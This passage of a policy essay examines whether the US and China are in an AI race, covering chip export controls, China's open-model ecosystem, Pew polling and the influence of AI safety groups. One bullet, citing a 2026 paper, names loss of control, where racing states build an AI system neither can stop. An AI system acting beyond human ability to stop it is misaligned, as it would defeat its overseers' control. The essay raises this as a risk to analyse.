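China clearly wants to be strong in AI. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping, who told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and a Chinese computer scientist, who called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. The race narrative is the more specific claim that Beijing is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world.

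There is much less evidence for that. Liu points out in Transformer that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not tried to pool the country's compute, which a state effort to build AGI would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

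Some people go further and call the race a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the only real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. This fits the published plans, but it may give too little weight to Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the government could adopt their goal if it started to look achievable.

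That possibility is central to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, partly because they see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But it might feel compelled to start if Washington keeps insisting that a race is under way. Such a race would be dangerous in three ways:

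- **Losing:** China might get there first.
- **War:** A government might hand nuclear decisions to AI, misjudge the balance of power, or attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage.
- **Loss of control:** Both sides might neglect safety and build a system that neither could stop.

They also reject the idea, which Leopold Aschenbrenner made popular in 2024, that America should race ahead and later use part of its lead to work on safety. One reason is that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

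Rendall and colleagues cite America's looser chip rules, including the approval of H200 sales, as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced either. By that standard, the bills ARI supported would make America look more like a country in a race.

Some of their recommendations would be compatible with chip controls, since none of these would require Washington to sell chips to China. They want governments to share research on keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They also want Chinese experts included in international discussions of AI safety.

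There is little evidence that race language has already damaged cooperation. Rendall and colleagues cite *When the Chips Are Down* for the claim that racing encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. Samm Sacks, the China specialist, told Liu about a 2025 meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the White House's AI Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of harm that critics predicted. It also concerns the American government's language, which Beijing has far more reason to study than ARI's press releases. The two governments still started talks on AI in 2026.

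### What chip controls changed in China

Chip controls may have influenced China more than speeches did. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American restrictions and Chinese retaliation lead to harsher measures on both sides. It warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in places like the Taiwan Strait.

The best data on how Chinese developers responded come from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which examines activity on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy events. The study counted forks, the copies that developers make of a project so that they can change it. Around these events, weekly forks of language model projects associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per project, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. For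 projects associated with the United States, the rise was 0.012, or about one extra fork every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

Chinese researchers also shifted toward making AI cheaper to run and adapt after the October 2022 controls. Both changes fit the theory that developers who expect to lose access to foreign technology will invest in models they can run and modify themselves. But the study shows only an association. Beijing was already promoting open-source software in its national plans before the controls, and Chinese interest in open models could have grown faster for other reasons.

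If the controls did push China toward open models, they worked against one of their main safety purposes, limiting how many people could build dangerous AI. Anyone can download an open model and retrain it, and its developer cannot take it back. Jin and colleagues found that in every size class, the best versions retrained by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases. The controls could therefore have enabled more people elsewhere to adapt a large model, even as they reduced the number of Chinese companies training one.

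China's open models then gave Americans new reasons to talk about a race. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the model's weights. Axios reported that K3 had "erased America's AI lead". Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* suggested that this reaction might be unwarranted. If chip controls helped produce models like K3, they indirectly strengthened the race narrative, and a safety group that had argued for the controls would share responsibility for that even if it had never mentioned a race.

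### What voters were asked

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 22-28 survey of 3,488 adults on how important they think it is for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. Among adults under 30, 26 percent said extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and older.

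Pew also asked which country was more advanced. Thirty-six percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. People who think China is ahead are not necessarily keener to race. Forty-three percent of Democrats said China was ahead, compared with 30 percent of Republicans, but 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

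These questions do not show whether Americans would give up safety for speed, because respondents could want American leadership without having to choose between the two. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll did offer that choice, and about three-quarters preferred caution to speed, though the question's wording favored caution.

Both results can easily be true. In Pew's survey, 77 percent thought American leadership was at least somewhat important. If 75 percent of the same people preferred caution, at least 52 percent would have to hold both views, because the two figures add up to 52 more than 100. This calculation is rough because the polls were two years apart and asked different people, but it suggests that a lawmaker can promise American leadership and still have voters' support for safety rules. The race narrative seems to have persuaded many Americans that leading matters, but not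 that safety has to suffer.

### What the groups could have added

It is hard to believe that ARI and the other safety groups made the average member of Congress much more worried about China, because they arrived late and with little money. Altman, Zuckerberg, Palantir, the Pentagon, both presidents and most of the hawks who wrote the chip bills would have used the language of a race even if the safety groups had not. According to the Cairo Review, the idea of a contest that only one country can win has taken hold among American policymakers and most think tanks. Leading the Future alone raised more than $100 million, about 85 times what the AI Policy Network wanted for its lobbying in 2025. The comparison is inexact because super PACs pay for elections, not meetings with congressional staff. The gap also narrowed in 2026, when Public First Action said it had raised $80 million.

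A small effect can still matter if it reaches influential people. A congressional aide who ignores Meta's advertisements about China because Meta paid for them can't ignore ARI for the same reason, because ARI takes no corporate money. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have had a similar effect. Abiri quotes the company's 2025 submission to the White House, which supported efforts to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance", alongside similar statements from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models, but a reader of all three submissions would have seen that even the company best known for worrying about AI agreed that America had to stay ahead.

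Nobody has measured this effect. A researcher could compare how congressional offices talked about AI before and after they began working with a safety group, but the offices that agreed to work with one were probably already interested in China. In the starting case of the invented example used earlier to weigh chip controls, America had a 45 percent chance of spending its lead on safety. The groups' language would have to lower that chance by more than 7.5 points to make the controls harmful overall. If it lowered the chance by 2 points, the controls would still help, but their value would fall from 1.2 to 0.88.

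The greater harm may have come from what the groups did not say. Washington already had many people arguing that America must win, but few whom hawks would listen to about the danger of winning a race to something nobody can control. ARI had the trust of some hawks, but it did not warn them of this danger in its letters on chips.
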